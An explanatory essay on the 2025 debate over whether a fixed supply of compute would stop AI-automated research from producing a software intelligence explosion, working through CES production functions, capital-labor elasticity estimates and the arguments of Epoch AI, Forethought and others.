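# Do Compute Bottlenecks Block a Software Intelligence Explosion? The 2025 Dispute

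## The question and how the dispute began

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI technology, the improved systems do the same work better, and progress speeds up with each round. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, an early computer scientist who wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off such an explosion and leave human intelligence far behind. A software intelligence explosion is one in which the stock of computer chips stays fixed and all the gains come from better software. Some authors call this a "software-only singularity".

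In 2025 economists and AI forecasters disputed whether a software intelligence explosion could happen. Both sides were willing to suppose that AI would one day do all the work of AI researchers. They disagreed about what would follow if the number of chips did not also grow.

### What an AI lab does with its chips

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind own or rent very large numbers of specialized chips. They have to divide the computing power of these chips, called "compute", among several uses. One is the final training run, in which a large data center runs continuously for months to produce a new model. Another is inference, which means running existing models. Every answer to a customer uses inference compute, and so does every hour of work an AI system does inside the company.

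Labs also need compute for experiments. To test an idea for a better training method, a researcher will usually train one small model with the change and another without it, compare the two, and try the idea at a larger scale if it looks promising. Most ideas fail at some stage. The compute used for these experiments is called research compute, and most of the dispute concerns it. Shortages of other kinds of compute could also matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Tom Cunningham, Lukas Althoff, Basil Halperin and colleagues, 2026) treats experimental, inference and training compute as separate potential bottlenecks for automated research.

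The other main input to research is thinking. Toner and colleagues divide the work roughly between research scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve compute, and research engineers, who write the code, monitor experiments and fix bugs. Economists call all of this cognitive labor, whether people or AI systems do it. Frontier companies already give part of it to their own models, often before releasing them to the public.

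### How the feedback loop would work

In this debate, software means nearly everything about an AI system apart from the hardware. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, include the design of the neural network, the training algorithm, the choice of data, and the "scaffolding" of prompts and tools that lets a finished model act on its own. Some software progress improves efficiency, so a lab gets the same performance from less compute. Eth and Davidson cite an Epoch AI estimate that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. After considering gains that this figure misses, they settle on roughly six months. Other software progress gives models new abilities, as when further training on human feedback made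 usable assistants out of programs that continued a piece of text. Eth and Davidson suspect that such gains matter more than efficiency, though nobody has a good way to measure them.

Suppose AI systems can do every task in AI research. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained the model can then run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated that the number of copies was probably in the hundreds of thousands for a frontier model of early 2025, and they expected it to reach many millions within a few years. The first automated researchers might accomplish much less than those numbers suggest. If a system has to "think" for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts. But the copies would be looking for better software, which would reduce the compute each copy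 needs. If that compute halved, the same chips could run twice as many researchers.

This loop does not have to accelerate, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. In an example invented by Eth and Davidson, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so the first doubling takes two months. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the second doubling requires six papers and the third eighteen, they take three months and four and a half months, and progress slows. If the second doubling requires only three papers, it takes a month and a half, and later ones come faster still. If that second pattern continued without limit, infinitely many doublings would occur within eight months. Some physical limit would prevent this, though Eth and Davidson see no reason to think it lies just above human-level AI.

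In the example, research is nothing but writing papers. No researcher in it ever has to wait for a chip to test an idea.

### Why a fixed supply of chips might stop it

Davidson explains the objection in a follow-up note, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Machine learning is an empirical field, so researchers have to run experiments to learn which methods work, and experiments take compute. Many automated researchers would help at first by catching bugs and choosing experiments more carefully. Past some point, though, all the chips would already be running well-chosen experiments, and another million researchers would have no chips left for their own experiments.

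Someone who expects an explosion might accept this and still think labs will settle at a very fast pace of progress. Skeptics answer that ideas get harder to find. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each later one takes more experiments, and progress at a lab with fixed compute will slow even after its experiments are as good as they can be.

Eth and Davidson concede that all their evidence on the speed of software progress comes from years when labs were also rapidly acquiring chips, so it does not easily settle the dispute. The better algorithms may have come mainly from researchers' work or from the growing number of experiments they could run. Some algorithms may also work only at scales that nobody previously had enough hardware to try. If so, each increase in hardware made new, easy discoveries possible, and a lab with fixed hardware would have to do without them.

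### The course of the dispute

The dispute began in March 2025 with *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. They mainly argued that AI would create most of its economic value by doing ordinary jobs. AI research looked like a possible exception because of the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development, but they argued that a shortage of compute for experiments would probably stop the loop early. They said that no good estimate existed of how far cognitive labor can make up for missing compute in AI research, so they used a figure from American manufacturing as a guide. The views are the two researchers' own, and Epoch's newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, carries a notice that the institute does not necessarily endorse what appears there.

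Eth and Davidson's report followed on 26 March, published by Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI and where Davidson works. They thought a software intelligence explosion was fairly likely once AI had automated AI research, if hardware stayed constant. But they named the shortage of compute for experiments and the months that each new training run takes as serious obstacles.

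In the last days of March, the discussion moved to X. Tamay Besiroglu, a colleague of Erdil's at Epoch, pointed out that software and hardware had progressed at very similar rates, both before and after the rise of deep learning, and that the same was true of other kinds of software. Besiroglu took this to suggest that the two are complements, meaning that a shortage of one limits what more of the other can do. In the same exchange, Natalia Coelho clarified the units of a published range of estimates for labor and capital and noted that it also indicated complements.

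Davidson's note appeared on 4 April as a direct reply to Epoch. Davidson called the compute bottleneck the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, but gave seven reasons to think the economists' figures overstate it, and guessed that a shortage of compute would probably not slow the explosion until it was well advanced. In the comments below the note, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, went further and challenged the economic formula itself, arguing that the supply of chips had grown enormously faster than the number of researchers without making either input useless. Davidson found this argument compelling against the simplest form of the model, but less so against a form that counts only large experiments.

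Erdil and Besiroglu left Epoch that spring to found Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. Their skepticism was unusual. According to the description of a podcast interview with them, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, they did not find an intelligence explosion plausible but expected the whole economy to end up doubling every year or two. On 16 May Epoch published a guest essay on the same question, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, by Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab. Josephson (2025) started from *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI improves itself to superintelligence within a few years.

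Up to this point nobody had tried to estimate the key quantity from data on AI labs. Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale posted such an estimate in June and released it as a paper, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), at the end of July. Their model gave opposite answers depending on whether they assumed that research needs compute in general or needs experiments that grow with the largest training runs. Later in the year, Whitfill and Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, concluded in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that statistical analysis of existing data had yielded most of what it could. They proposed, among other things, giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how much each discovered.

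In July 2025, people from AI companies, government and universities met for a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Toner and colleagues' report on the workshop, *When AI Builds AI*, came out in January 2026. It lists compute among the candidate bottlenecks and records no consensus on whether automated research would make progress accelerate or level off. It also warns that new data may not settle the disagreement in time, because people who expect an explosion can treat any apparent obstacle as temporary, and people who expect a plateau can treat any advance as confined to the easy tasks.

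Academic papers from 2026 have left the question open. Whitfill and Wu wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 report from the Elasticity Institute, with seven others. It lists a shortage of research compute among several things that could weaken the loop. In September, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) described the evidence on compute as mixed. According to that paper, the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but it is unclear whether they must. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), from October, models how AI labor replaces human labor in research and leaves possible compute limits to future work.

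### Why the answer matters

To show how the timing would differ in practice, Eth and Davidson work through two cases in which software takes a month to double when full automation arrives. In the explosive case, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, so the next three take 19 days, 12 days and about a week. In the other case, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year before progress slows substantially. Even without an explosion, then, AI systems that can already do the work of AI researchers could improve greatly within a year. The cases are illustrations, not forecasts, but they explain why Davidson speaks of going from human-level AI to superintelligence in "a few months or years".

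If progress depends on more chips, it has to wait for the physical work of making them. Erdil and Barnett note that AI could speed up that work too, but only after companies had put it to use throughout the semiconductor supply chain and probably in much of the surrounding economy. They argue that waves of automation would disrupt ordinary jobs and change public opinion about AI well before the most dramatic effects arrived.

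A software intelligence explosion could take place inside the data centers of a few companies. Ho and Whitfill warn that it might concentrate economic and military power in those companies or their home countries, and that progress could accelerate before most of the world knew about it. It would also weaken some rules that governments have considered. Many proposals for governing AI rely on hardware, such as tracking who owns chips or requiring safety tests for any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. Eth and Davidson point out that fast software progress would soon make compute thresholds obsolete, because a lab could build a far more capable system on the same chips and stay under the limit. They also want regulators to monitor research inside the companies and test the strongest systems used internally.

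## How complementary inputs would cap automated research

Erdil and Barnett made the skeptics' case in a few paragraphs of their essay for Epoch AI. It has five steps:

1. AI research needs both cognitive labor and compute for experiments.
2. The two are complements, so a shortage of compute limits what more labor can do.
3. Labor and capital are complements elsewhere in the economy too. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between them (σ), which measures how easily one replaces the other, is about 0.7.
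4. AI research is probably similar.
5. So if AI multiplies the labor while the number of chips stays fixed, the extra labor soon adds little, and the feedback loop stalls until someone makes more chips.

Epoch AI's earlier article *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a simpler model, in which researchers' effort is the only input, to examine whether the feedback loop would speed up ("foom") or die away ("fizzle"). Erdil and Barnett summarize the estimates from that work as making a software-only singularity about as likely as not. But the article includes the caveat that experiments probably matter too, in which case the model would overstate the chances of a singularity. By March 2025, Erdil and Barnett thought that researchers' effort alone most likely could not improve software by many orders of magnitude.

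The inference from factories to AI labs has the least evidence. Erdil and Barnett call their evidence low-quality and accept that σ might be 1 or more in AI research, which would make a singularity possible in principle. They conclude only that people should treat a singularity as unlikely by default.

### The formula and its ceiling

An elasticity of 0.7 means that if wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machinery, factories use about 7% more machinery per worker. That is too little to offset the higher wage, so labor's share of their spending rises. With an elasticity of 1, they would use 10% more machinery per worker and labor's share would stay the same. With an elasticity above 1, labor's share would fall.

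Erdil and Barnett do not write down a model that connects this number to the speed of AI research. Davidson's note for Forethought supplies one, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. It gives the output from two inputs on the assumption that σ is the same whatever their ratio:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is research compute and L is cognitive labor. All three equal 1 today. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labor. The substitution parameter ρ is related to σ by σ = 1/(1−ρ). When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements. An elasticity of 0.7 gives ρ of about −0.43, which Davidson rounds to −0.4.

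The formula is easiest to understand at ρ = −1, where it becomes Y = 1/(α/K + (1−α)/L). With α = 0.5, this could describe a lab that spends half the time for each advance on experiments and half on thinking. Unlimited labor would cut the thinking time to nothing, but the experiments would take as long as before, so progress could be at most twice as fast.

Other negative values of ρ also produce a ceiling. Raising L to a negative power gives a number that shrinks toward zero as L grows, so the labor term eventually drops out of the formula. What remains is (αK^ρ)^(1/ρ), which equals α^(1/ρ) times K. With K fixed at 1, the maximum speed is therefore α^(1/ρ), as a multiple of today's pace. Davidson assumes α = 0.5, which gives these values:

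| ρ | σ | Maximum speed (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | about 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | about 100 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | none |

As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes Y = K^α × L^(1−α), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function. More labor then always helps, with diminishing returns and no upper limit. With α = 0.5, the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of labor, so a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast. Eth and Davidson assumed this case in their report on the software intelligence explosion.

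Small differences in ρ have a large effect on the maximum when ρ is near zero. Moving ρ from −0.2 to −0.1 raises the maximum from 32 to more than 1,000, and no one has measured ρ for AI research nearly that precisely. Davidson's rounding also has some effect, because an elasticity of exactly 0.7 gives a maximum of 5, not 6. Davidson thinks any maximum below 10 is implausible and uses this as an argument against the economists' figures.

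### What happens before the ceiling

No lab will ever have unlimited labor, so the path toward the maximum matters as well. Davidson thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0 in AI research. Within that range, according to the Forethought note, the exact value makes little difference while total cognitive labor is ten to a thousand times the human contribution, and a big difference once it is 100,000 times or more. The formula, again with α = 0.5, gives the following speeds:

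| Labor (today = 1) | Speed at ρ = −0.4 | Speed at ρ = −0.2 | Speed under Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 15 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |

Davidson's claim holds at ten times today's labor, where progress at ρ = −0.2 is about an eighth slower than under Cobb-Douglas. But the difference is hard to call small at a thousand times today's labor, where progress is only a third as fast as under Cobb-Douglas. At 100,000 times, it is about a sixteenth as fast.

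A thousandfold increase may also come very early. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that a single frontier developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI systems reach expert level at running costs like today's. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers, so on those figures a lab would have around a thousand times today's labor on the day it automated its research. The compute shortage would already limit it to a third of the speed that Cobb-Douglas predicts. If the first automated researchers think as slowly as in Eth and Davidson's pessimistic example, where ten million copies do the work of a few thousand experts, the lab would start near the top of the table.

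Ten times today's pace would still deliver a decade of software progress in a year, so Davidson's broader conclusion, that compute would not block the early stages, holds up better than the claim about small differences. But a feedback loop depends on how much the next batch of researchers speeds up progress. At ρ = −0.2, doubling today's labor makes progress 40% faster. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 times today's labor makes it only 14% faster, and going from 100,000 to 200,000 times makes it 6% faster. Under Cobb-Douglas, every doubling makes it 41% faster.

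### How much weight compute should carry

The maximum speed is as sensitive to α as it is to ρ. At ρ = −0.4, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the maximum from about 6 to about 10, while raising α to 0.67 brings it below 3. At ρ = −0.2 the range is much wider, from about 98 at α = 0.4 to about 7 at α = 0.67.

Davidson chose 0.5 as a rough guess. In the discussion below the note, he reasoned that labs pay top researchers very high salaries while those researchers ask for more compute, so neither input alone can be holding progress back. This supports a middle value but does not distinguish 0.4 from 0.67.

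A lab's spending can be used to estimate α more exactly. When K and L both equal 1, α is the percentage by which the pace rises when compute rises by 1%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows that if a lab minimizes its costs, this percentage equals compute's share of research spending. If such a lab could make more progress by spending its next dollar on chips than on hiring, it would shift money toward chips until a dollar achieved the same either way. Real labs may not allocate money this well, but how they divide it still indicates what they believe each input is worth.

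Ho and Whitfill guess in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that compute accounts for between 59% and 75% of research spending, with a central figure of 67%. Setting α to 0.67 considerably weakens Davidson's case. At ρ = −0.2, the maximum speed falls from 32 to about 7, and a thousandfold increase in labor makes progress only about four times as fast. Even under Cobb-Douglas, the same increase makes progress only about ten times as fast. The spending figures are guesses, since labs do not publish full breakdowns of their research budgets, but they suggest that Davidson's table overstates the potential for an explosion, whatever the right value of ρ.

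### Fast progress and accelerating progress

A maximum research speed would stall the feedback loop only if ideas also get harder to find. Otherwise, a lab capped at 32 times today's pace could keep making 32 years of progress every year, which most people would regard as an explosion.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* defines a software intelligence explosion as growth in AI technology whose rate keeps rising as the technology improves, with compute and human labor fixed. This excludes temporary bursts. A lab that suddenly gained a million automated researchers could work many times faster than before, but it wouldn't meet the definition if its growth rate then fell.

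In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu model how a cap affects the loop. In their model, the CES formula determines research effort, and the growth of software efficiency depends on that effort and the efficiency already reached. If σ is below 1 and research compute is fixed, effort cannot rise above its ceiling. Progress could then keep accelerating only if each advance made the next proportional advance easier to find. In that case, a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion without any automation, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

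Eth and Davidson estimated that software efficiency doubles about every six months. Suppose research effort reaches a ceiling of 32 times today's level, and each doubling requires twice as much research as the one before. The next doubling would take about six days, and the four after it would take 11 days, 23 days, a month and a half, and three months. Software would be 32 times more efficient after about half a year. The following doubling would take six months, as it does today, and progress would keep slowing.

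This helps explain Erdil and Barnett's claim that an elasticity of 0.7 would make any software-only singularity fizzle out after "less than an order of magnitude of improvement in efficiency", meaning less than a tenfold gain. They show no calculation, and Davidson, who was not sure where the figure came from, tried to reconstruct it in the Forethought note. With ρ = −0.4 and α = 0.5, the maximum speed is about 6, so an explosion could never become very fast, and diminishing returns would slow it as it neared that speed.

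The reconstruction limits the speed of improvement, whereas Erdil and Barnett's claim is about the total improvement. If software efficiency triples each year at today's pace, a lab that sustained six times that pace would improve it more than 700-fold in one year. Deriving a total improvement below tenfold also requires an assumption about how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Economists measure the returns to research with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles once. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the growth rate of efficiency A is proportional to F^λ × A^(φ−1), where F is research effort, λ describes how well researchers can work in parallel, and φ describes how past progress affects new progress. If F can rise to at most M times today's level, the growth rate can exceed today's only until A has risen by a factor of M^r, where r = λ/(1−φ). With M at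 about 6 and r at 1, efficiency improves about sixfold before progress slows to today's pace. That fits Erdil and Barnett's "fizzle out" claim, if the phrase means falling back to today's speed.

The result depends on r. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three areas of AI run from 1.2 to 1.9. The total improvement is about eightfold at 1.2 and about 27-fold at 1.9, so "less than an order of magnitude" is reasonable at the lower end of the range but too low at the upper end. Setting α at 0.67 would keep the improvement below tenfold across the whole range.

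Removing the ceiling does not guarantee an explosion. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if AI research follows a Cobb-Douglas production function in which compute has a weight of two-thirds, the effective returns to research fall to a third of their estimates, and all the reduced values are below the level an explosion requires.

### Matching growth rates

In addition to citing manufacturing, Erdil and Barnett noted that, among various kinds of software, AI had seen both the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest software progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. Besiroglu observed on X that the two rates also matched in earlier years and for other software. If compute limits what researchers can discover, software should improve only about as fast as compute grows, and this is roughly what happened.

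Erdil and Barnett were more cautious than Besiroglu. They thought the match showed that compute for experiments is at least important to software progress, but not whether compute and researchers are complements. One reason for caution is that the labs' workforces also grew quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that each year staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold, the total stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold, and algorithms became about three times as efficient. Because all of these grew at once, it is hard to tell from the record whether compute and researchers are complements, as Eth and Davidson had conceded about their own evidence.

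In an earlier post, *Efficiency and resource use scaling parity*, Erdil had also offered an explanation that doesn't require complementarity. Suppose performance is the product of the resources used and the efficiency of their use, and an organization invests in both. It will divide its budget so that the last dollar spent on either one improves performance by the same amount. If the budget grows steadily, spending on each factor grows at the same rate, and each factor grows at a rate proportional to its own returns to investment. Resources and efficiency then grow at similar rates where their returns are similar, even if neither improves the other.

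The pattern appears in very different fields. Erdil attributes about 60% of the progress in computer vision from 2012 to 2022 to more compute and data, and 40% to better algorithms. Chess programs owe roughly half of their improvement between 1997 and 2015 to each. Economic growth in China and India often divides about evenly between more capital per worker and higher productivity, although experiments are not the usual explanation for that growth. The model's numerical predictions have a mixed record. It predicts returns of 0.3 for productivity in the American economy, almost exactly what economists had estimated, but about 1 for machine-learning software, where the published estimate that Erdil cites is 2.5. Erdil found none of the possible explanations completely satisfactory.

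The growth rates of software and chips now look less closely matched. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimated software progress at about tenfold a year, counting all stages of training, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. The number of chips has grown much more slowly than tenfold a year, but the range is so wide that the original match remains possible.

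The same article describes another way software could depend on hardware. Some algorithms save more compute the larger the training run. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind current language models, needed about 6 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 operations, and 26 times less at 3×10^16. Because labs kept training larger models, a few such inventions could have produced years of rapid gains in measured efficiency. Those gains would stop if training runs stopped growing, however many researchers a lab had. This is a better argument for the skeptics than the matching rates alone, though it concerns training compute more than experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this limit might be avoidable. Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because they expected larger training runs, and with a fixed number of chips they would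 have reason to look for other kinds.

### Past automation of research

Erdil and Barnett also observed that people had already automated a good deal of research without dramatically accelerating science. Specialized software libraries had taken over much of the programming, language models had begun to speed up the rest, and laboratories had acquired many kinds of labor-saving equipment, but the benefits were rather small. They infer that research tasks are fairly strong complements, so when some are sped up, the others still hold up the work.

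They acknowledge that this does not directly show how research effort as a whole combines with experiments. It is also what one would expect to see before an explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a formula for the limit on partial automation. If AI can do a share s of the tasks and people must do the rest, unlimited AI labor multiplies research output by at most (1−s)^(−1/(1−σ)), where σ measures substitution between tasks. At the paper's value of σ, 0.61, the limit is 1.8-fold when a fifth of the tasks are automated, about sixfold when half are, and more than 360-fold when nine-tenths are. Modest results from automating a few tasks are therefore weak evidence of what automating nearly all of them would do.

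AI companies have automated much more of their research since Erdil and Barnett wrote. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that the share of approved code written by AI at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision went from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

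Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether such gains are large enough for progress to accelerate without growth in other inputs. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models into one score. In their model, progress accelerates only if each additional point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising. The number of chips grew rapidly over the same period, so even a clear acceleration would not have shown what automated researchers could do with a fixed supply of chips.

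## What economy-wide estimates say about labor and capital

Erdil and Barnett's manufacturing figure and the wider range that others quoted on X both come from economists who were studying other questions, often why workers' share of income has fallen.

### From local wages to a figure for US manufacturing

Oberfield and Raval's *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2021) studies the fall of more than 15 percentage points in labor's share of income in American manufacturing over several decades. Erdil and Barnett took their figure of 0.7 from the paper's 2014 working version.

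Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that the history of wages, machinery and output alone is not enough to determine the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital. If factories buy more machines while wages are rising, they may be replacing expensive workers, or they may be buying new kinds of machines that they would have wanted anyway. To separate the two explanations, researchers need differences in wages that are unrelated to technology.

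*The Micro Elasticity of Substitution and Non-Neutral Technology* (Raval 2018) compares manufacturing plants in parts of the United States with different wages. It uses the Census of Manufactures, which covers more than 180,000 plants every five years. Plants in different places pay roughly the same price for machines, but the wage gaps between places last for many years, so plants have had time to adapt to them. Where wages were 10% higher, plants used only about 3% to 5% more capital per worker, which means an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 to 0.5.

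High wages might also reflect more skilled workers or better technology. To check, Raval used only the part of wage differences caused by outside factors, such as a pleasant climate, which makes people willing to accept lower pay. The estimates stayed between about 0.3 and 0.6. Any remaining error of this kind would push them toward 1, so the true elasticity could be lower.

Manufacturing as a whole is more flexible than a single plant, because customers respond to prices too. When wages rise, plants that employ few workers gain a cost advantage and sell more. In the simplest version of Oberfield and Raval's model, the elasticity for the whole group of plants is

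σ_total = (1 − χ)σ + χε

Here σ is the elasticity within a plant, and ε measures how strongly customers react to differences in price. The index χ measures how much plants differ in their reliance on capital. It is 0 if they all use the same mix of capital and labor, and 1 if some use only capital and the rest only labor.

In 1987, χ averaged about 0.1 within industries and the plant-level elasticity about 0.43. The customer response, adjusted for the materials that plants buy, averaged 2.9. The elasticity for a typical industry was therefore 0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 2.9, or about 0.68. Accounting for shifts between industries raised the estimate for all of manufacturing to 0.72.

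By 2007 it had fallen to 0.54, partly because customers had become less responsive to price and partly because plants had become less flexible. Oberfield and Raval's overall range is 0.5 to 0.7. Allowing for plants that open and close gives lower and upper bounds that average 0.35 and 0.65 across years. Erdil and Barnett's figure is at the top of the published range, and a lower figure would strengthen their case.

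About a third of the substitution between labor and capital in manufacturing comes from sales moving between plants. An AI lab has no customers who choose among its experiments, though its managers can move resources toward projects that need less compute. If they can move only a few resources this way, the plant-level elasticities of 0.3 to 0.5 are the better comparison.

### How widely the estimates differ

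The range of 0.45 to 0.87 that Natalia Coelho discussed on X comes from a meta-analysis by Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, which pooled 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. The range is their long-run estimate for the US economy as a whole, and they rejected the Cobb-Douglas value of 1 throughout.

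In terms of ρ, the range is −1.22 to −0.15. With equal weights on compute and labor, the maximum speed is about 1.8 times today's pace at ρ = −1.22 and about 100 times at ρ = −0.15. Both skeptics of an explosion and people who expect one could find support in this range.

An earlier version of the analysis, *The Elasticity of Factor Substitution Between Capital and Labor*, used 738 estimates from 41 studies and put the elasticity at 0.6 to 0.7. Adding more data did not narrow the range.

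In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021) reached a much lower figure from a larger collection of 3,186 estimates in 121 studies worldwide. With each study weighted equally, the average was 0.9, close enough to 1 to make Cobb-Douglas look reasonable, but they found that strong publication bias had inflated it. Researchers who get an elasticity of zero or below will probably try another method, because such a value makes little economic sense, while an estimate that is too high by the same amount looks plausible and gets reported.

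Without this kind of selective reporting, precise and imprecise estimates should have about the same average, but in the literature the imprecise ones are higher on average. Gechert and colleagues used this pattern to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find, and the average fell to 0.5. It fell to 0.3 when they also gave more weight to methods they considered better. The two choices that mattered most were comparing industries instead of countries and using evidence on how demand for capital responds to its price. The upper end of their confidence interval is 0.6.

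In their meta-analysis, Knoblach and colleagues attribute the wide variation in results mainly to assumptions about how technology changes over time. Gechert and colleagues find in theirs that these assumptions have little systematic effect. They also remark that an economist can find some published support for whatever value between 0 and 1.5 they want to justify.

*The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2013) gives a well-known estimate of about 1.25 for the elasticity. It uses data on 59 countries between 1975 and 2012, a period when computers and other technology made investment goods cheaper. With an elasticity above 1, cheaper capital reduces labor's share of income. Labor's share did fall further in countries where the price of investment goods fell faster, and the estimate is based on this relationship.

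At that value, research would have no maximum speed. A thousand times as much labor would make progress about 96 times as fast, compared with 5 times at an elasticity of 0.7 and 2 times at 0.5. But Karabarbounis and Neiman acknowledge that most estimates are below 1, and Gechert and colleagues identify comparison between countries as one of the practices that produce high estimates. Oberfield and Raval also conclude that cheaper or more abundant capital cannot explain the fall in labor's share in American manufacturing.

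### Estimates from research itself

An estimate from research and development is more relevant to AI research than one from factories. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, fitted a CES function to American R&D from 1968 to 2019. They measured output by new patent applications and labor by the work of scientists, engineers, technicians and similar occupations. For capital, they used accumulated R&D investment, depreciated at 15% a year. Their two preferred models give elasticities of substitution of 0.76 and 0.79, both significantly below 1.

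The table compares these results with the others, using equal weights throughout.

| Source | What it covers | σ | ρ | Maximum speed (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gechert and colleagues, preferred methods | 121 studies, many countries | 0.3 | −2.3 | 1.3 |
| Gechert and colleagues, corrected for publication bias only | The same studies | 0.5 | −1 | 2 |
| Oberfield and Raval | US manufacturing | 0.5 to 0.7 | −1 to −0.43 | 2 to 5 |
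| Knoblach and colleagues | US economy | 0.45 to 0.87 | −1.22 to −0.15 | 1.8 to about 100 |
| Growiec and colleagues, preferred models | US research and development | 0.76 to 0.79 | −0.32 to −0.26 | 9 to 14 |
| Karabarbounis and Neiman | 59 countries | 1.25 | 0.2 | none |

The R&D figures imply a higher maximum speed than Erdil and Barnett's 0.7 does, but the corresponding values of ρ are still below Davidson's preferred range of −0.2 to 0. The weight on capital matters as much here as it did before. Growiec and colleagues set it at one-third in the model that gives 0.79, because they had no reliable data on capital's share of research costs, and estimated it at 0.42 in the other model. With these weights, the maximum speeds are about 67 and 16. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill guess for AI labs, the maximums fall to about 5 and 4.

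This evidence is also weaker than the plant data. Growiec and colleagues used a single country's time series, so the 1978 proof applies, and they had to assume how the productivity of researchers and equipment changed over time. Their elasticity estimates ranged from 0.74 to 2.53 depending on that assumption. They prefer the models with estimates near 0.8 because those fit the data much better, but these models also allow the productivity of R&D capital to rise and fall in long waves, which makes a close fit easier to achieve.

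Their measure of capital is also an imperfect guide to chips. National accounts treat research spending, including researchers' pay, as investment, so the capital stock includes much besides laboratories and computers. How easily a company can replace accumulated research with new researchers is a different question from how easily an AI lab can replace missing chips.

Growiec and colleagues argue that ideas have not become harder to find, and that researchers lack the capital to find them. The shortage of capital seems to support the skeptics, who predict the same for automated AI research. But the claim about ideas seems to weaken their case, because a ceiling on research effort stops the feedback loop only if ideas do get harder to find. That claim depends on counting patents. New applications per unit of research labor rose by about 1% a year, but as a proportion of the patents already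 in force, they fell by about 1.3% a year per unit of labor. Models of an intelligence explosion concern proportional improvements in software, so the falling series is the closer parallel, and it is consistent with ideas becoming harder to find.

### From factories to AI labs

In the note for Forethought, Davidson objects that estimates like these can provide only a weak prior, a starting guess that better evidence should easily override. A washing-machine factory, in Davidson's example, has much less to gain than an AI lab from optimizing every part of its operations, and it has no obvious equivalent of testing an idea in a smaller experiment. The data also cover only the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster.

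Davidson's more general objection is that applying these estimates to an intelligence explosion requires a "truly heroic" extrapolation. According to Davidson, the ratio of labor to capital in these studies usually varies by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would raise labor by several orders of magnitude with compute fixed.

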